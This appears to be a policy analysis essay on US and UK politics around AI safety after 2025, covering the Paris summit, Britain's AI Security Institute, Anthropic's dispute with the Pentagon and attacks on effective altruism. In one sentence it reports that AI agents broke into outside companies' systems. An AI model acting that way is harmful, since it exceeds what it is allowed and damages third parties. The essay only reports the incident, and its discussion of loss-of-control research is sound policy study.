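Vance opened his speech on 11 February by contrasting AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", with AI opportunity (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI must stay free from ideological bias, and AI should make workers more productive without replacing them.

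Vance's most quoted phrase, "hand-wringing about safety", came in a passage about energy. He said that countries would win the AI future by building reliable power plants and chip factories, and he complained that America's friends were driving reliable power out of their countries. He was arguing that caution slows construction, which would apply to any kind of safety.

About a minute and a half later, he said that the companies asking most aggressively for regulation were often the ones already ahead in the market, and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule proposed by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent. He went straight on to complain that governments, businesses and non-profit organisations had pushed "ahistorical social agendas through AI", citing image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

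Vance's distrust of large companies connects the two complaints, which he made side by side, as Cruz had in his speech the previous July. He had just warned against letting AI be dominated by "massive players" who wanted to censor users or control their thoughts, so in his account the same firms were asking for protective rules and manipulating the public. He did not say in this passage that safety rules and diversity policy were the same project, though a listener could easily have come away thinking so.

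Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who worries about severe risks from AI, judged these complaints separately in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He thought Vance was right about ideological bias and about excessive regulation in Europe, but wrong to see the push for safety as mainly a plot to benefit big technology companies, because those companies mostly lobby against regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill to authorise US AISI in 2024, which partly supports Vance's view, though the bill would have imposed no binding rules on them.

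Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He also spent much of the speech on European internet and privacy law, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. These subjects had more to do with trade and rivalry with China than with fairness or extinction.

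### Two refusals to sign

About 60 countries and international bodies signed the declaration, including China, India, Japan and Canada. The United States and Britain did not, although both had signed similar declarations at the earlier summits.

The US government gave no specific reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration, Davies noted in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Euronews, 2025). CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the text's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentioned reports of American concern about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cited an official from a signatory country who was at the talks and said the language on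 multilateralism had put the US off.

That official's account is the closest to first-hand evidence, and it is about multilateralism. Kraus lists the international agreements and bodies that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term, from the Paris climate agreement to the World Health Organization. A text that made "international governance" a priority and repeatedly deferred to the United Nations would have been awkward for his government even without the word "inclusive". The word must have made signing harder, because Trump had spent his first weeks back in office attacking diversity, equity and inclusion. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, had told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

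The progressive vocabulary therefore probably contributed to the American refusal, but the refusal does not seem to have set back policy on catastrophic risk, because the document would not have required the United States to do anything about it.

Britain gave a longer explanation for not signing. A government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal properly with harder questions about national security. Downing Street insisted that the decision was not about the US. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so environmental language is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated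 the government's explanation almost word for word.

Some people doubted the British government's explanation that it had refused to sign the declaration because the text was too vague. One person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", which seems inconsistent with that explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it difficult to identify anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might have been more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

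The official explanation is at least accurate about the text, and Bradley had made the same complaint before Britain declined to sign. He objected that the leaked draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems, the work that Britain's institute did. But he also said that if the US declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Both motives may have influenced the decision, and a government unimpressed by the declaration had little reason to annoy Washington by signing it.

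### Complaints from both camps

People worried about catastrophe were among the declaration's harshest critics. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. Yoshua Bengio, who had led about a hundred experts in writing the International AI Safety Report, said that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the opportunity. Governments had commissioned the report after the 2023 summit, and the Paris organisers gave it a side event. Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks did so, but CSIS found that none presented theirs at the summit. Wildeford noted that Mistral had not published one.

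The Future of Life Institute even urged countries not to sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, said afterwards that countries had refused because the declaration was weak. This matches Britain's stated reason, but there is no sign that the Trump administration wanted a stronger text. Wildeford was glad that neither Britain nor the United States had signed, and blamed the declaration for splitting the international community over the wrong issues.

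The people most concerned with present harms did not get what they wanted either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Euronews that the declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute also regretted the absence of the safety commitments made at previous summits. That regret is slight evidence that the two camps could still want the same thing.

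Others were pleased that talk of extinction had faded. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the declaration's shift away from the "AI safety" framing, though as their title suggests they were otherwise disappointed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* regretted that Britain had not signed, because its signature would have helped marginalise what the article called speculative risks. That article and Wildeford's agree that the declaration moved away from catastrophic risk, and disagree only about whether that was good.

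Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* offers several possible explanations for the shift from a "Safety" summit to an "Action" summit: new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. An association with fairness is not among them, although Whittlestone had been writing about the split between near-term and long-term concerns since at least 2020 and was well placed to notice if that association had been to blame.

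### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes including the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

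Most of the attention went to the announcement's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start".

These statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding remit, which had included testing advanced models for biased outputs and discrimination. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, added that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, including biased AI in transport and emergency services. Hogarth's claim is more defensible as a description of where most of the effort went. He said he had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks to the public, and a body can have a subject in its remit without assigning many people to it. But if the institute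 had done no work on bias, the government would not have needed to say that such work was stopping.

Kyle softened the wording ten days later. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of tackling bias and discrimination, and the department's work on "AI assurance", which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) made the same points and claimed that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

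### The critics' objections

Birtwistle had no such reassurance on the day of the announcement. He told The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government was explicitly cutting bias from the institute's scope and might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against AI. That risk also mattered to the government, which hoped to spread AI through the economy.

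Kyle's statement answered part of this objection by showing that some work on bias would continue, but it did not replace what Britain had given up. The institute had the staff to test the most advanced models and had access to them, sometimes before release, which a fund for developing fairness tools does not give anyone.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation usually critical of the large AI companies, objected on grounds of security rather than bias. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, noted that Britain was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence, and said that such models were themselves a security danger because attackers could exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She feared that the British institute would examine them superficially "under the banner of security" and pass them as fit for use too soon. She wanted evaluators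 to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

The government had given her a reason to raise the subject by announcing, in the same press release, an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's models could improve public services. A separate unit signed it, and the institute did not depend on the agreement for its tests. Still, the same government was now seeking Anthropic as a supplier and testing its models for dangers. Narrowing the institute's focus to severe risks did not address this problem, and a wider remit would not have solved it.

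### What happened to the work on loss of control

Meyer thought the institute had also stopped paying attention to the possibility of AI "running amok". This was a fair reading of the February press release, which described people misusing AI and never mentioned a system escaping control. Kyle's later statement and letter contradict Meyer's view. Citing Bengio's report, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, that the country must not ignore them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

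The institute's later work supports what he said. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for outside research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and keeping them under human control. The institute also remained much better funded than the American centre. In a 2026 comparison, ABC News put the institute's budget at roughly $80 million a year.

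On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech that Downing Street titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that Labour had abandoned loss of control as a concern. But it cannot prove what ministers believed when they renamed the institute, because changes in AI between 2025 and 2026 probably explain much of its urgency.

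### Why a Labour government gave up the work on bias

Labour had no obvious ideological reason to dislike work on discrimination. Meyer's explanation was that Britain was falling into lockstep with Trump. He cited its refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration and the similarity between Kyle's remarks and Vance's.

The best documentary evidence for this is the phrase "freedom of speech" in the press release. Free speech had not been among the four testing priorities in the institute's founding paper, but Vance had just made it one of his main themes in Paris. A British official listing what the institute did not do had little reason to mention it unless writing with an American audience in mind. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also made a point of praising US companies for taking security risks seriously.

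Other details fit less well with the idea that Britain changed the name as a concession to Washington. Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own, although CSIS reported widespread rumours in Paris that the Americans would soon drop "Safety" too. Kyle told Parliament that none of the economic benefits of AI would be possible unless Britain could reduce the risks, whereas Vance had treated worry about safety as a distraction from building. None of the British documents shows that anyone in Washington asked for the change, though a government making such a concession would probably not write it down.

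The government publicly explained the change as growth policy. Its press release has "unleash growth" in the title and refers to its new plan for the AI industry, published a few weeks earlier. The government argued that a stronger institute would give the public more confidence in AI and so encourage people to use it. This explains why ministers presented the change as good for the economy, but not why they singled out bias. The institute was not a regulator, so its tests for discrimination cost British businesses almost nothing. By the government's own reasoning, those tests might even have increased public confidence.

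The remaining explanation is that the institute's leaders and ministers already cared more about severe risks. Hogarth's comment and Kyle's statement both support this. So does Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, three days before the renaming, on the stated grounds that the text was weak on national security. All three accounts come from people defending a decision, so they should be given somewhat less weight. The continued research on loss of control is better evidence, because it cost money and did nothing to please an American administration that had little interest in the subject in early 2025.

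This preference probably explains what the institute kept, and the wish to please Washington probably explains why the government publicized what it was dropping. Ministers could have let the work on bias shrink without a press release, but they named both bias and freedom of speech as subjects being dropped, three days after Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship.

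## Attacks on catastrophic-risk advocates after the fairness agenda was removed

By the end of July 2025 the Trump administration had abandoned most of the federal fairness agenda, but hostility toward people who warned about catastrophic risk grew after that. If their association with that agenda had been the main cause, the hostility should have eased.

The continued attacks are only weak evidence against blaming the association with fairness. Some states still had their own fairness laws, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024, so the association still had some basis. Attacks over fairness could also have declined while a new dispute prompted others. The attackers' stated objections therefore matter, as well as whether the attacks continued. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but the reasons they choose show what they expect their supporters to care about.

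Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the main case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns in public about the dangers of AI. Parts of the government were on good terms with the company when the fairness agenda ended. In July 2025, the month of Trump's order against "woke AI", the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August, the company and the government's central purchasing agency announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

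### David Sacks's two charges

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk in which he called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Ted Cruz had made the same argument in 2024, and it did not depend on the fairness agenda.

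Sacks made his other charge after Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks first attacked Hoffman for funding legal campaigns against Trump, then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

404 Media took Sacks to mean that Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and had backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols. Those protocols concern catastrophic risk, and the law does not require bias testing. If Sacks meant SB 53, he was applying the "woke" label to a law with almost no connection to the fairness agenda.

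He may have meant the ten-year ban instead, in which case the charge makes more sense. The ban would have blocked state laws on both algorithmic discrimination and catastrophic risk, so anyone who opposed it to protect the catastrophic-risk laws was also protecting the discrimination laws. The ban's drafters had combined the two issues, and Anthropic could not have separated them by keeping quiet about fairness.

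Amodei responded later that month with a statement that did not name Sacks. He cited studies that found Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased". He answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the company had supported SB 53 only after it exempted all but the largest developers. He also listed times Anthropic had praised or worked with the administration, including its support for the AI Action Plan.

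The point about the exemption is stronger, because a law that exempts small companies is poorly suited to crushing them, though it doesn't rule out a longer plan to lower the thresholds later. The point about slant is weaker, because conservatives had been complaining that the leading models in general leaned left, and a model can lean left without being the only one that does.

Sacks had other grievances that had little to do with either charge. He faulted Amodei for attending the World Economic Forum in Davos rather than Trump's inauguration, and for Anthropic's hiring of Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI. Amodei had also urged his associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, and in January 2025 he opposed the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

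### The Pentagon dispute

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove all but two, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human control.

Amodei gave practical reasons for both restrictions in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions were only contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

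Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. The argument was therefore mostly about who had the right to decide.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

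Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had attacked "woke AI" in January, when he announced that the military would use Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Semafor reported that he had Anthropic in mind.

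President Trump and the defence secretary both used the word "woke" about Anthropic, seven months after the administration had removed fairness from its own policy. But neither of the disputed restrictions concerned race, sex or the treatment of different groups. "Woke" had become a general insult for a company that Trump considered left-wing and disobedient, and his specific complaint was that Anthropic had tried to make the military obey its terms of service.

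The Pentagon's choice of suppliers supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 it launched a new AI platform for its staff, starting with Google's Gemini, even though Gemini had generated images of America's founding fathers as Black in 2024. Anthropic lost its contracts after refusing a term that the Pentagon demanded.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the judges disagreed about his motive.

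Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, blocked most of the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and that the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the military installed it. The remaining justification was a lack of "trust", which officials attributed partly to the company's hostility in the press. Lin also thought the officials' conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and by August the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

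The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a broader 2018 law. In an April order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), it had described the company's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation. The majority also held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, since Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version.

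Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address deceptive acts such as sabotage and that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked. Under her reading, the designation was unlawful regardless of what the government thought of Anthropic's politics.

Lin thought the administration acted against the company because it had criticized the government, while the appeals court thought it was because the company refused to sign. Neither explanation involves AI bias. Lin's would be better evidence of the administration's attitude to catastrophic risk, because it means the administration punished the company partly for speaking about the dangers of AI. On the appeals court's explanation, any supplier that insisted on the same two restrictions would have been treated the same way, even one with no interest in those dangers.

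The company's opponents outside government also focused on who controlled the use of its technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) gave the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected that the military could not depend on a supplier that reserved control over lawful uses of its technology.

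Some conservatives and libertarians sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. The Cato Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, supported the company in the appeal, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, and by then the Pentagon had stopped using the company's products.

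### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and later lifted them. The episode bears on the test mainly because of the arguments around it. Sheehan (2026), in *Anthropic's Actions Speak Much Louder Than Words*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, criticised the company over competition with China and national security. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, blamed the harm to Anthropic on Amodei's failure to communicate properly with the administration.

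Neither explanation involves fairness. Officials restricted Anthropic's products that summer because they were worried about one kind of catastrophic risk, attackers using models like Mythos. If they had imposed the controls to punish a "woke" company, it would be odd to lift them while its politics stayed the same.

### Trump and Sacks on the warnings of September 2026

The attacks widened in September, when the heads of several AI laboratories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Amodei, called for slower development after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Some Republicans in Congress took the warnings seriously, but Trump did not.

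On 14 September Trump called the alarm about AI part of a "sick conspiracy", according to *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu's (2026) report for Axios. He grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stirring it up. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". He also argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China.

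Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised Trump, suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He had long spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he said included former Biden officials. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, had helped set off the new push for regulation. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

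Trump and Sacks implicitly disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their businesses, while Sacks's theory of regulatory capture assumes that such rules help them. That theory remained popular. In October, Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics saw the safety campaign as a way to push aside American companies that favour open models.

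Neither man needed the fairness agenda for any of this.

### The memo on effective altruism

That same month the administration began calling its opponents effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to decide how their time and money can do the most good. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started it in 2009 with a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and it later became one of the main sources of money and staff for work on catastrophic AI risk.

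The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the post as part of a wider online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, a clear reference to the contract dispute.

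About a week later a memo on the movement began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser's main accusations were these:

- Effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline".
- They put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans.
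- They hold objectionable views on abortion and veganism, value animals so highly that they devalue human life, and would give "digital minds" something like civil rights.
- Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, helped to build the network, through ties the adviser called "The Anthropic knot".

The adviser also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor until his conviction for fraud, but did not connect him to the other accusations.

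The accusations that Curi and Caputo describe concern foreigners, shrimp, future generations and machines that may or may not have feelings, rather than racial equity. The basic grievance resembles the one about diversity policy, that an educated elite cares more about some favoured group than about ordinary Americans, but the favoured groups are now those the movement itself cares about. The adviser was directly attacking the belief that all lives count equally, which Seth Baum had identified behind much of the concern about advanced AI. People worried about extinction held that belief long before anyone joined their cause to the fairness agenda, so separating the two causes would not have spared them this criticism.

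The memo was right about some of Anthropic's connections and wrong about others. *Time* had found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband once ran a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. But Dario Amodei did not found the movement, and he and his sister have both said they don't belong to it. OpenAI also reportedly received $30 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving.

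Amodei was also an easier target than the other executives who had given the same warning. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies targeted him for his politics as well as his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against him meeting the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Musk had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, but he was also one of the loudest critics of "woke AI", and the memo attacked Amodei instead.

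A second hostile document reached the White House before Amodei dined with Trump on 27 September. Curi reported that the document, whose authors were unknown, said Amodei had "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking the president, and mocked his prediction about job losses. Hours before the dinner, Trump summed up his position on AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). Trump had called Amodei a left-wing extremist in February, but he may not have held that view very firmly, since he was willing to dine with him.

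### The grounds for attack compared

Some attacks still made the fairness charge. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, a conservative essay from Trump's second term, treats the whole AI safety field as a cover for progressive censorship. The table sorts the attacks by the reason the attackers gave. Control over military use has its own row because the Pentagon relied on it and it doesn't fit under any of the other reasons.

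| Stated ground | Who used it | Does it depend on a link with fairness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness ("woke") | Sacks, October 2025; Hegseth, January 2026; Trump, February 2026; The Dossier | Yes, though Trump was objecting to limits on military use |
| Democratic ties | Sacks, October 2025 and September 2026; Trump and the authors of the second document, September 2026 | Partly, since some former officials had run Biden's joint programmes |
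| Regulatory capture | Sacks, October 2025; critics of the laboratories, October 2026 | No |
| Rivalry with China | Sheehan, June 2026; Trump and Sacks, September 2026 | No |
| Disbelief in the risk | Trump, September 2026 | No |
| Cultural strangeness | Michael, White House officials and the memo's author, September 2026 | No |
| Control of military use | Hegseth and Michael, February and March 2026; Thayer, August 2026 | No |

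The word "woke" appears mostly in the attacks up to February 2026. By September the hostility was greater, and the president and his allies relied on disbelief, partisanship and the oddity of effective altruism. If fairness had been the main source of the hostility, the attackers would probably have kept attacking it, because that had worked so well in 2024.

### Whether the old association still mattered

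Bundling could still be to blame even if all this is true, because a reputation can outlast the policy that created it. By 2025 many conservatives had heard for two years that "AI safety" was another name for censorship, and they had no reason to reconsider when NIST edited a framework that few of them had read. On this view, Trump could call Anthropic "woke" in a dispute about weapons and expect people to understand him, because the disputes of 2023 and 2024 had already made the whole subject of AI safety seem left-wing.

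Sacks grouped "Woke AI" with "other AI regulations" in a single phrase. Kelly's move to Anthropic brought the company some of US AISI's association with work on bias. The Dossier's essay argues that the two causes help each other. It concedes that some people in the field sincerely fear superintelligence, but says that those who want to stop AI altogether make those who only want to control what it can say look moderate. A reader who accepts this argument will distrust a warning about extinction even if its author carefully avoids the subject of bias.

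Anthropic and effective altruism had plenty of ways to acquire a partisan reputation without the fairness agenda. Amodei backed Harris. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Some have argued for open borders or described gender as a social construct, and hostile social media accounts have used both views against them. The people involved would have held their political views whatever Biden had put in his executive order.

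Joining bias and catastrophic risk in one agenda may have made the "woke" label easier to apply, especially in Sacks's case. But Google was much more directly connected with "woke AI" than Anthropic was, and it kept the Pentagon's business. If old associations with fairness were driving the administration's hostility, Google should have suffered at least as much.

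## Republican support for measures limited to catastrophic risk

The attacks on Anthropic and effective altruism came mostly from Trump, his appointees and his allies in the technology industry. Republicans in Congress and the states were more divided, usually over the powers of the states or the burden on companies. Some wrote bills on catastrophic risk while the White House was dismissing it.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

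In 2025 House Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each provision directly affects the budget, so Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for states to receive money from a $500 million AI infrastructure fund. Maria Cantwell warned that a loophole also put $42 billion of broadband money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune.

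Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were the firmest Republican opponents of Cruz's moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so these four could remove it if every Democrat also voted against it. John Cornyn of Texas was also uneasy because his state had just passed an AI law, but he doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology. Angela Paxton, a Republican in the Texas legislature, called the moratorium "federal overreach" that would stop the state from protecting children against AI-generated pornography.

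On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Republicans were less united than the count suggests. Just days earlier, Blackburn had accepted a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned the deal. By the time of the vote, the provision was so clearly lost that even Cruz voted to remove it.

The Republican objections were mainly about children, consumers and states' rights, and hardly at all about extinction. But one advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that politicians on their own side, including Cruz, had once worried about AI "going rogue".

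The Senate vote on the moratorium is poor evidence that Republican senators feared a catastrophe. It is better evidence of how much the fairness agenda mattered to them. The moratorium would have pressured Colorado to give up its law on algorithmic discrimination, so a senator whose main goal was to stop "woke AI" had a good reason to support it. The four early opponents preferred to leave the states their powers, even though they knew Democratic states would use some of them to pursue fairness.

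### Colorado's law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

As passed, Colorado's 2024 law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed it.

In the last months of 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. Both laws concern catastrophic risk and do not require tests for bias. They also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

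Later that year, Congress declined a second time to block state AI laws, and on 11 December Trump tried to block them by executive order. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), he told several agencies to find and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding federal grants from states that had them.

Trump's order singled out Colorado's law, repeating the "woke AI" complaint. He said the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups. He did not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which New York's governor had not yet signed. Both measures could still be called onerous, and David Sacks's promise to leave state laws on children's online safety alone would not have protected them. This is roughly what one would expect if the administration disliked fairness laws for their content and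 catastrophic-risk laws for the burden on companies.

Some prominent Republicans objected to the executive order anyway. Ron DeSantis, who had complained about "woke" chatbots in 2023, said that an executive order couldn't block states and that Florida would go on regulating AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called the order "entirely unenforceable". The Republican Congress was also less thorough than the White House about removing fairness from its own texts. According to Lau and colleagues, the annual defence law it passed that month requires intelligence agencies to track their AI models' safety, efficacy and fairness. The same law addresses the "woke AI" complaint by barring agencies from making suppliers alter models to favour particular viewpoints.

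In March 2026 the White House set out which state laws it wanted Congress to override. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, as well as control over how their own agencies use AI. But they would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The catastrophic-risk laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulate little else, so this would affect them directly. Colorado's fairness law, which the White House had attacked first, would be only partly exposed because it also covers employers and lenders that use AI.

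### Hawley and loss of control

In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to test advanced AI systems. The department would estimate the likelihood of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers who released a system without taking part in the testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

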